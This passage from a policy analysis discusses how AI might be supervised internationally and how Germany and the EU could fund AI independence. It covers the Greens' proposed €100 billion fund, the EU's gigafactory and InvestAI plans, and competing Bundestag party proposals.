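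The nuclear system also does not apply equally to all states. The five states that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers, including the United States and China, may keep their weapons and accept inspections only at sites they choose to offer. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea expelled the inspectors and announced its withdrawal. If the IAEA finds a breach, it can report the state to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. An AI agency built in the same way would have the least power over the United States and China, where supervision matters most.

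Civil aviation may be a better example. The UN panel lists it with medicine and cybersecurity as fields that learned to manage high-risk systems through incident reporting and independent scrutiny. An international organisation sets safety standards and audits how well each state supervises its airlines, but national authorities inspect the aircraft. The EU bans airlines it considers unsafe, including nearly all the airlines of some countries whose authorities supervise them badly. If AI supervision were divided the same way, American inspectors would examine American models, and foreigners would check only whether the inspectors did it properly. Trade secrets would be safer, but other states would have to trust the American inspectors much of the time.

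### Would the leading states agree?

According to Tanner and colleagues' summary of the UN panel's report, the United States holds about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China holds about 15 per cent. An agreement that included neither country would cover at most a tenth of that computing power. The United States now prefers voluntary arrangements, while China is building its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization, whose founding agreement 29 countries signed in July.

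Supporters of an agreement can point to a new channel through which the United States and China will alert each other to AI incidents. The White House announced it on Friday, the day of the Bundestag debate, and Beijing confirmed it on Saturday. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the channel to the nuclear hotline and quotes both statements, which use different names for the technology. The White House calls it "super intelligence", Donald Trump's preferred term. The two rivals distrust each other, but they agreed to the channel because neither wants to mistake an accident for an attack.

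The agreement is narrow. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing models before release. It adds that Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. Exchanging test methods could eventually produce a common standard, since laboratories that measure the same thing in the same way can agree on their findings. But the exchange would not give either country the right to check the other's models, and Germany would gain nothing from it unless the two countries decided to share.

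Even governments that sign might cheat. Supporters reply that inspections can be useful without catching every breach. If each hidden training run had an independent 30 per cent chance of discovery, a state that attempted five would have an 83 per cent chance of being caught at least once. Whistleblowers would make discovery more likely, because a large training run involves many people. This argument is good for rules that a state has to break repeatedly, but much weaker if one undetected model would be enough to cause the harm.

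Another objection is that an agreement would restrain only careful developers, while companies in countries that do not sign move ahead. Supporters can reply that the EU could bar models from countries that do not meet an agreed standard, much as it bars unsafe airlines. Developers that wanted European customers would then have a reason to comply, whatever their own governments thought. But this would work only on developers that sell something, and would not stop an army from building a model for itself or a company from giving its weights away.

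Brantner said that countries could create standards and supervision by working together, which is realistic for standards. The EU has detailed standards, the institutes can help make the tests comparable, and Germany could promote both at the UN meeting in May. Supervising American and Chinese laboratories before they release a model would require the consent of both governments, which have so far promised each other little more than a warning when something goes wrong.

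## European independence and the €100 billion fund

If the United States and China will not let others inspect their laboratories, Germany and its neighbours can still try to depend on those laboratories less. The American embargo on Anthropic's newest models, which cut off users abroad in June 2026, gave Franziska Brantner an argument for this over the summer. Lenhard and colleagues called the embargo a wake-up call for Europe in the Greens' motion of 2 July. The Commission has no power to make an American company supply its models, although it can order a developer to withdraw a dangerous one.

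### Two meanings of control

"Control" of AI can mean checking what developers do or not depending on them. The full headline of the dpa-AFX story, *KI-Debatte im Bundestag*, uses *Kontrolle*, which usually means checking, for the first and *Souveränität* (sovereignty) for the second. The Greens had already combined the two ideas in *Vertrauenswürdige Künstliche Intelligenz ermöglichen* (Lenhard, von Notz and colleagues, 2025), a motion that Brantner also signed. It called for Germany to apply the AI Act faster and strengthen its digital sovereignty.

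A country can have AI supervision without technological independence, or the reverse. Germany now has supervision, partly through Brussels, but still depends on American models. If a European company trained a powerful model on European computers and no authority tested it, foreign governments could not switch it off, but criminals could misuse it as easily as an American one.

Independence can make supervision easier. European inspectors could enter a data centre in Bavaria, which they cannot do in Texas. A domestic AI industry would also train engineers whom the German AI security institute could later hire.

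Supervisors are cautious about restricting a model that many institutions depend on. Suppose half of Germany's hospitals write their discharge letters with one American model, and the Commission finds a serious danger in it. Withdrawing the model would leave those hospitals without the software the next morning, so the Commission would hesitate, and the developer would know it. A second supplier would make withdrawal much less disruptive, and it would hardly matter whether that supplier was European.

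A government that funds its own developers has a different reason to hesitate. When it has money and jobs at stake in a company, it is a less credible inspector of that company. In 2015 American authorities, not German ones, exposed Volkswagen's manipulated diesel engines. The state of Lower Saxony holds 20 per cent of the votes in Volkswagen, though that doesn't prove that anyone in Germany deliberately ignored the manipulation. An EU fund would raise the same problem, because the Commission normally manages EU spending programmes and also supervises general-purpose models through its AI Office.

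The fund could also strengthen supervision by attaching conditions to its money. Germany probably can't force developers to submit unreleased models for testing without new EU law, but the fund could require this in its contracts. The requirement would bind only the companies that took part, so it would not cover the American models that most worried the speakers in September.

### What Brantner proposed

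ПРАЙМ reported the size and general purpose of Brantner's fund but gave no source for the money, end date or list of what the fund would buy.

Brantner was probably referring to the plan in the Greens' July motion, which gives the same sum and is more specific. In it the Greens ask the German government to support a strong Competitiveness Fund in the EU's next long-term budget and to oppose across-the-board cuts to the Commission's proposal. They want at least €100 billion for AI "and the necessary digital key technologies and infrastructures". That wording could cover chips, data centres and networks as well as models, so the amount for AI in a narrow sense might be much smaller.

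Paper 21/5754, published by the Deutscher Bundestag, describes how the Competitiveness Fund would work. It would merge 14 separate programmes under one set of rules with a single entry point for applicants, and combine public with private investment. It would concentrate on four areas:

- clean industry;
- digital technology;
- health, biotechnology and farming;
- defence and space.

The Commission's original proposal set aside roughly €50 billion for the digital area, so reaching the Greens' figure would require about doubling that amount or taking money from elsewhere in the budget.

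The EU's next long-term budget runs from 2028 to 2034, so money from it would arrive in 2028 at the earliest. All 27 governments have to agree on the total. In July 2025, the German government welcomed the emphasis on competitiveness but rejected the overall increase the Commission wanted. If it holds to both positions, more money for AI means less for something else, such as farm subsidies, whose supporters would resist cuts.

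Joint borrowing would be another source of funding. France, Spain and Belgium are pressing for common European bonds, according to the introduction to a parliamentary question (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026). German governments have usually resisted joint borrowing, though Angela Merkel's government accepted it in 2020 for the pandemic recovery fund. Brantner is not reported to have proposed it for AI, and the July motion does not propose it either.

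Germany pays between a fifth and a quarter of the EU budget, so its share of €100 billion would be €20 billion to €25 billion, or about €3 billion to €3.6 billion a year over seven years. One year's share would pay for the German AI security institute for around forty years, at the €75 million a year that Bitkom wants for it. Testing AI costs much less than building it, so a government that can't afford the fund can still afford good supervision.

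### What €100 billion would buy

The fund would spend €20 billion a year if spread over five years, a period chosen only for illustration, or about €14 billion a year over the seven years of the EU budget. According to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (October 2026), Amazon alone plans about $220 billion of capital spending for 2026, which is nine or ten times €20 billion. Fortune's figures for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta total up to $740 billion, and €20 billion is about 3 per cent of that.

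The comparison is a little unfair because Amazon's total includes warehouses, and much of what these companies build serves customers worldwide. Europe could become less dependent without matching their spending.

A €100 billion fund would pay for 20 "AI gigafactories" with about two million advanced chips in total, at the price implied by the Commission's existing plan. In February 2025 the Commission announced a €20 billion fund for four of these very large data centres, each with about 100,000 chips, according to heise online's *EU plans AI gigafactories*. That is €5 billion per site, or about €50,000 per chip including the building and everything else.

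If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, one such site performs 4 × 10^19 and could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 29 days. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, as Jared Kaplan wrote in December, so a single gigafactory would have enough computing power for the final training run of a leading model. Running a leading company would also require computers for failed experiments and for customers, and money to pay researchers who know which experiments to try.

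Computing power is therefore only part of what the fund would have to provide. If Europe lacks the people and customers, 20 gigafactories could end up serving foreign developers or standing half empty. The Greens seem to have seen this danger, since their motion ties new computing capacity to solid estimates of demand to avoid overcapacity.

### What the EU has already announced

The EU has announced larger sums than Brantner's, but most are investment it hopes to "mobilise", which includes money from other sources as well as its own.

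| Programme | Sum | Whose money | Stage when announced or reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in the EU's regular research and digital programmes | About €1 billion a year | Public | Running |
| InvestAI, February 2025 | €200 billion | About three quarters from companies and investors | Target |
| Gigafactories, part of InvestAI | €20 billion | Public and private | Target |
| Scaleup Europe Fund | No total given | Public and private, under private management | Planned in May 2025 |
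| Technology sovereignty package, 2026 | A further €100 billion | Split unclear | Announced |

The gigafactory plan shows how loose such figures are. In April 2025 the same €20 billion was for up to five sites, not four, according to APA Science's *EU-Kommission will KI-Gigafabriken schaffen*. *EU-Kommission will Hürden für Einsatz von KI abbauen* (2025) reports that the German AI association, the KI Bundesverband, was disappointed and spoke of a strategy with many announcements.

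The Scaleup Europe Fund is for companies that already have a product and need more than €100 million to grow. The Commission wants to use EU money to buy stakes in them (Gülen, 2025, *EU plans new Scaleup Europe Fund for AI and quantum tech*). Unlike with a grant, taxpayers would share in the profits if a company succeeded. But shareholders also lose money when a supervisor delays the company's product, so buying stakes worsens the conflict of interest.

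Open Future's *From frameworks to factories* (2026) is a study of how the EU funds AI and whether anyone can verify the investment claims. The two largest claims total €300 billion, but that sum is a poor measure of spending. Companies may have planned their investments anyway, the EU may count money it had already budgeted under another name, and even firm public commitments can take years to pay out.

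The same uncertainty affects Brantner's figure. If all €100 billion came from the EU budget over seven years, annual spending would be about fourteen times the €1 billion a year that the regular programmes were to spend on AI. If the fund counted private money in the same proportion as InvestAI, only about €25 billion would be public, or €3.6 billion a year. The July motion asks for the sum to be "provided" through a budget, which suggests public money, but the Competitiveness Fund mixes public and private money. Until the Greens say whether they mean public money alone, no one can tell whether the EU has met their demand, and the Commission could claim that the €100 billion in its 2026 package already does.

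### Four plans for independence

Every large group in the Bundestag says it wants Germany to depend less on foreign technology. They disagree mainly about who should pay and whether regulation makes that harder to achieve.

| Plan | Regulate less | Fund more | Build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greens, July 2026 (21/6825) | Faster permits for test settings; keep the AI Act | At least €100 billion through the EU budget | Specialised industrial models, data centres, test facilities |
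| AfD, March 2026 (21/4833) | Faster permits and funding decisions | All research, to 4 per cent of GDP by 2028 | A European "AI Airbus" led by Germany |
| AfD, June 2026 (21/6354) | Cut EU bureaucracy by at least 80 per cent | Private venture capital; no sum named | Nuclear and coal power, secure networks |
| Coalition | Faster planning and permits | €500 billion national infrastructure fund, mostly for other things | Transport and digital networks |

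In their motion, the Greens argue that Germany's best chance lies in smaller models for industry, trained on data from its factories, rather than in putting everything into the race for ever larger models. The state would help as a customer, particularly in critical infrastructure. Only 7 per cent of German start-ups have ever won a public contract, according to the motion. Small firms would get vouchers for approved AI products. The government would have to list the country's digital dependencies and set binding dates for reducing the critical ones.

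This is a sensible industrial policy, but it only partly addresses the risk that the United States will again withhold a frontier model. A specialised model that predicts when a machine tool will fail does not replace a frontier model that can find flaws in a hospital's software. If the United States did withhold it again, German industry might cope well while German cyber defence did not.

The idea of an "AI Airbus" comes from the AfD rather than from a pro-European group. *Technologische Souveränität durch deutsches Fachwissen sichern* (Jünger, Höchst and colleagues, 2026) proposed a joint European project to develop language models, data infrastructure and computing capacity under European law alone. Germany would lead the project, and other countries could join. Ruben Rupp signed the proposal, so his group's interest in independence was on record even though nobody reported him mentioning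 it in September. The AfD also wanted to stop foreign investors from buying research-intensive technology companies and, like the Greens, to favour European products in public purchasing.

The motion offers Airbus, the European Space Agency (ESA) and the physics laboratory CERN as models, though they work differently. Airbus has to satisfy the airlines that buy its aircraft. CERN builds instruments that no single country could afford and publishes its findings. ESA gives each country's industry contracts roughly in proportion to what the country pays in, which keeps governments committed but means that contracts do not always go to the best supplier. The AfD's plan resembles ESA most, because it assigns each country a field in advance, with space going to France, chip manufacturing to the Netherlands and AI to Germany. France is unlikely to accept this division, since it has the EU's best-known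 developer of language models, Mistral.

Germany spent about €129 billion on research and development in 2023, or 3.1 per cent of GDP, according to the motion's figures. Meeting the 4 per cent target that year would have taken €166 billion. The extra €37 billion is more than Brantner's fund would spend a year in the whole EU. But the target covers all kinds of research, and companies do most of it, so the government could not reach it by decree.

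The AfD's June motion, *Deutschland in die KI-Zukunft bringen* (Jünger, Rupp and colleagues, 2026), instead puts cheap electricity first. It calls for Germany to return to nuclear power, keep burning coal and lift the sanctions on Russia. Its demand to cut bureaucracy comes with an alternative, "a new organisation" that would guarantee German access to the EU's single market. A government openly considering a replacement for the EU would struggle to recruit partners for the project the AfD proposed in March.

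The June motion also mentions Aleph Alpha, a Heidelberg company that many celebrated in 2023 as the German answer to ChatGPT. The company later stopped competing to build the leading language model and concentrated on specialised ones. The AfD lists this change among the signs of decline, while the Greens' reasoning implies that it was the right choice.

The coalition has no comparable single plan for AI. In the *Hambacher Positionen zu Wirtschaft und KI* (CDU/CSU-Fraktionsvorsitzendenkonferenz, 2025), the leaders of the CDU's and CSU's parliamentary groups pointed to the €500 billion infrastructure fund and called for faster permits so that projects could start. The fund pays for roads, railways and bridges as well as digital networks. Of the €500 billion, €100 billion goes to the states and municipalities, as much as Brantner wants for AI in all of Europe. Germany can evidently raise such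 amounts when a majority considers the purpose urgent.

The Kommission Wettbewerb und Künstliche Intelligenz, an expert commission for the economy ministry, gave the government advice that suits the Christian Democrats. Its *Abschlussbericht* calls for rules that attract venture capital and leave companies more freedom, and warns that the state's instinct to protect is no substitute for entrepreneurial courage. The commission defines sovereignty as the ability to act independently and build one's own infrastructure, not as isolation, and wants Europe to compete internationally as an equal.

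### The case against a large fund

The most obvious objection is that Europe would still import the chips. American companies design the leading AI chips, and a Taiwanese company manufactures most of them. If chips and related equipment make up 60 per cent of a gigafactory's cost, they would account for €3 billion of every €5 billion spent, and most of that would go to American and Asian suppliers. Land Hessen (2026), in a paper on digital sovereignty, expects that probably no country can build a fully independent chip supply chain, even in the long term. Hesse would instead start by making existing dependencies visible.

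The reply is that some kinds of dependence are worse than others.

| What Europe gets from abroad | What a foreign government could stop | When Europe would feel it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a model on the developer's computers | The access | At once |
| A model whose weights it has downloaded | New versions | Gradually, as better models appear |
| Chips installed in Europe | New chips and spare parts | Over some years |

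Buying chips still leaves Europe dependent on foreign suppliers, but a chip already in a German data centre keeps working after an export ban. This gives Europe time to react to a ban that could otherwise hurt it immediately. Europe also has bargaining power because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips.

The table also suggests a cheaper policy, which is for a government to keep tested copies of the best open-weight models on its own computers as a reserve. Anyone can download these models, which are mostly Chinese and only some months behind the leading ones. No one could take the copies back, and keeping them would cost a tiny fraction of €100 billion. But the government can't be sure that the developers hid nothing in the models, and developers can stop publishing new ones. European open models would be a better reserve, and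 the Greens ask for them but don't name a sum.

Critics can also say that Europe is too late. By 2028, when money from the next EU budget becomes available, American companies will have spent several more years and probably more than a trillion dollars. Whether Europe is too late depends on what independence requires. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a developer content to stay two years behind would need only a ninth of the leader's computation. Europe could afford that, and the resulting models would be good enough for discharge letters and machine tools. They would not be good enough for cyber defence, because attackers could use this year's model against defenders whose model is two years old.

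The record of state-led technology projects is poor. France and Germany announced a European search engine, Quaero, in 2005, but Germany had left by the end of 2006. Gaia-X, which the two countries started in 2019 and 2020 to make Europe less dependent on American cloud companies, admitted those companies as members and produced mostly common standards. Airbus succeeded, but it began in 1970 and did not deliver more aircraft than Boeing until 2003. Airliner models sell for decades, which gives a latecomer time to catch up. AI developers replace their models within months, so if a committee of 27 governments took a year to agree on a design, that design would already be out of date.

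Supporters can reply that the state need not choose the design. Brantner herself described a less centralised approach early in 2026, according to osna.fm's *German Greens Urge Europe to Assert Digital Independence Amid Trump's Rising Threats*. She wanted European countries to invest together and their governments to then make a point of buying European technology. The aim was to have secure European clouds within five to ten years. A hospital authority that orders a service and pays when it works takes less risk than a ministry that finances a laboratory. Buying European can still be expensive if the only European product is bad, since a guaranteed customer gives the supplier little reason to improve it.

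Some of the money may already exist in European pension funds and household savings. European pension funds put 0.02 per cent of their assets into venture capital, while American ones invest about 2 per cent, according to a motion on growth finance published by the Green member Katharina Beck (2026). European households hold €11.5 trillion in cash and bank deposits, and the motion estimates that up to €350 billion a year could be released if they saved in a way closer to Americans. That annual sum would be three and a half times Brantner's fund and would not need a new EU budget line. The AfD's June motion also calls for insurers and pension funds to supply more venture capital, one of the few points on which the two groups agree.

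However, private investment would not necessarily make Europe independent. Investors look for the best return, which may well be in California, and the owners of a successful European start-up can sell it to an American company. If governments want a supplier that stays in Europe even when leaving would be more profitable, they will have to bear some of the cost themselves.
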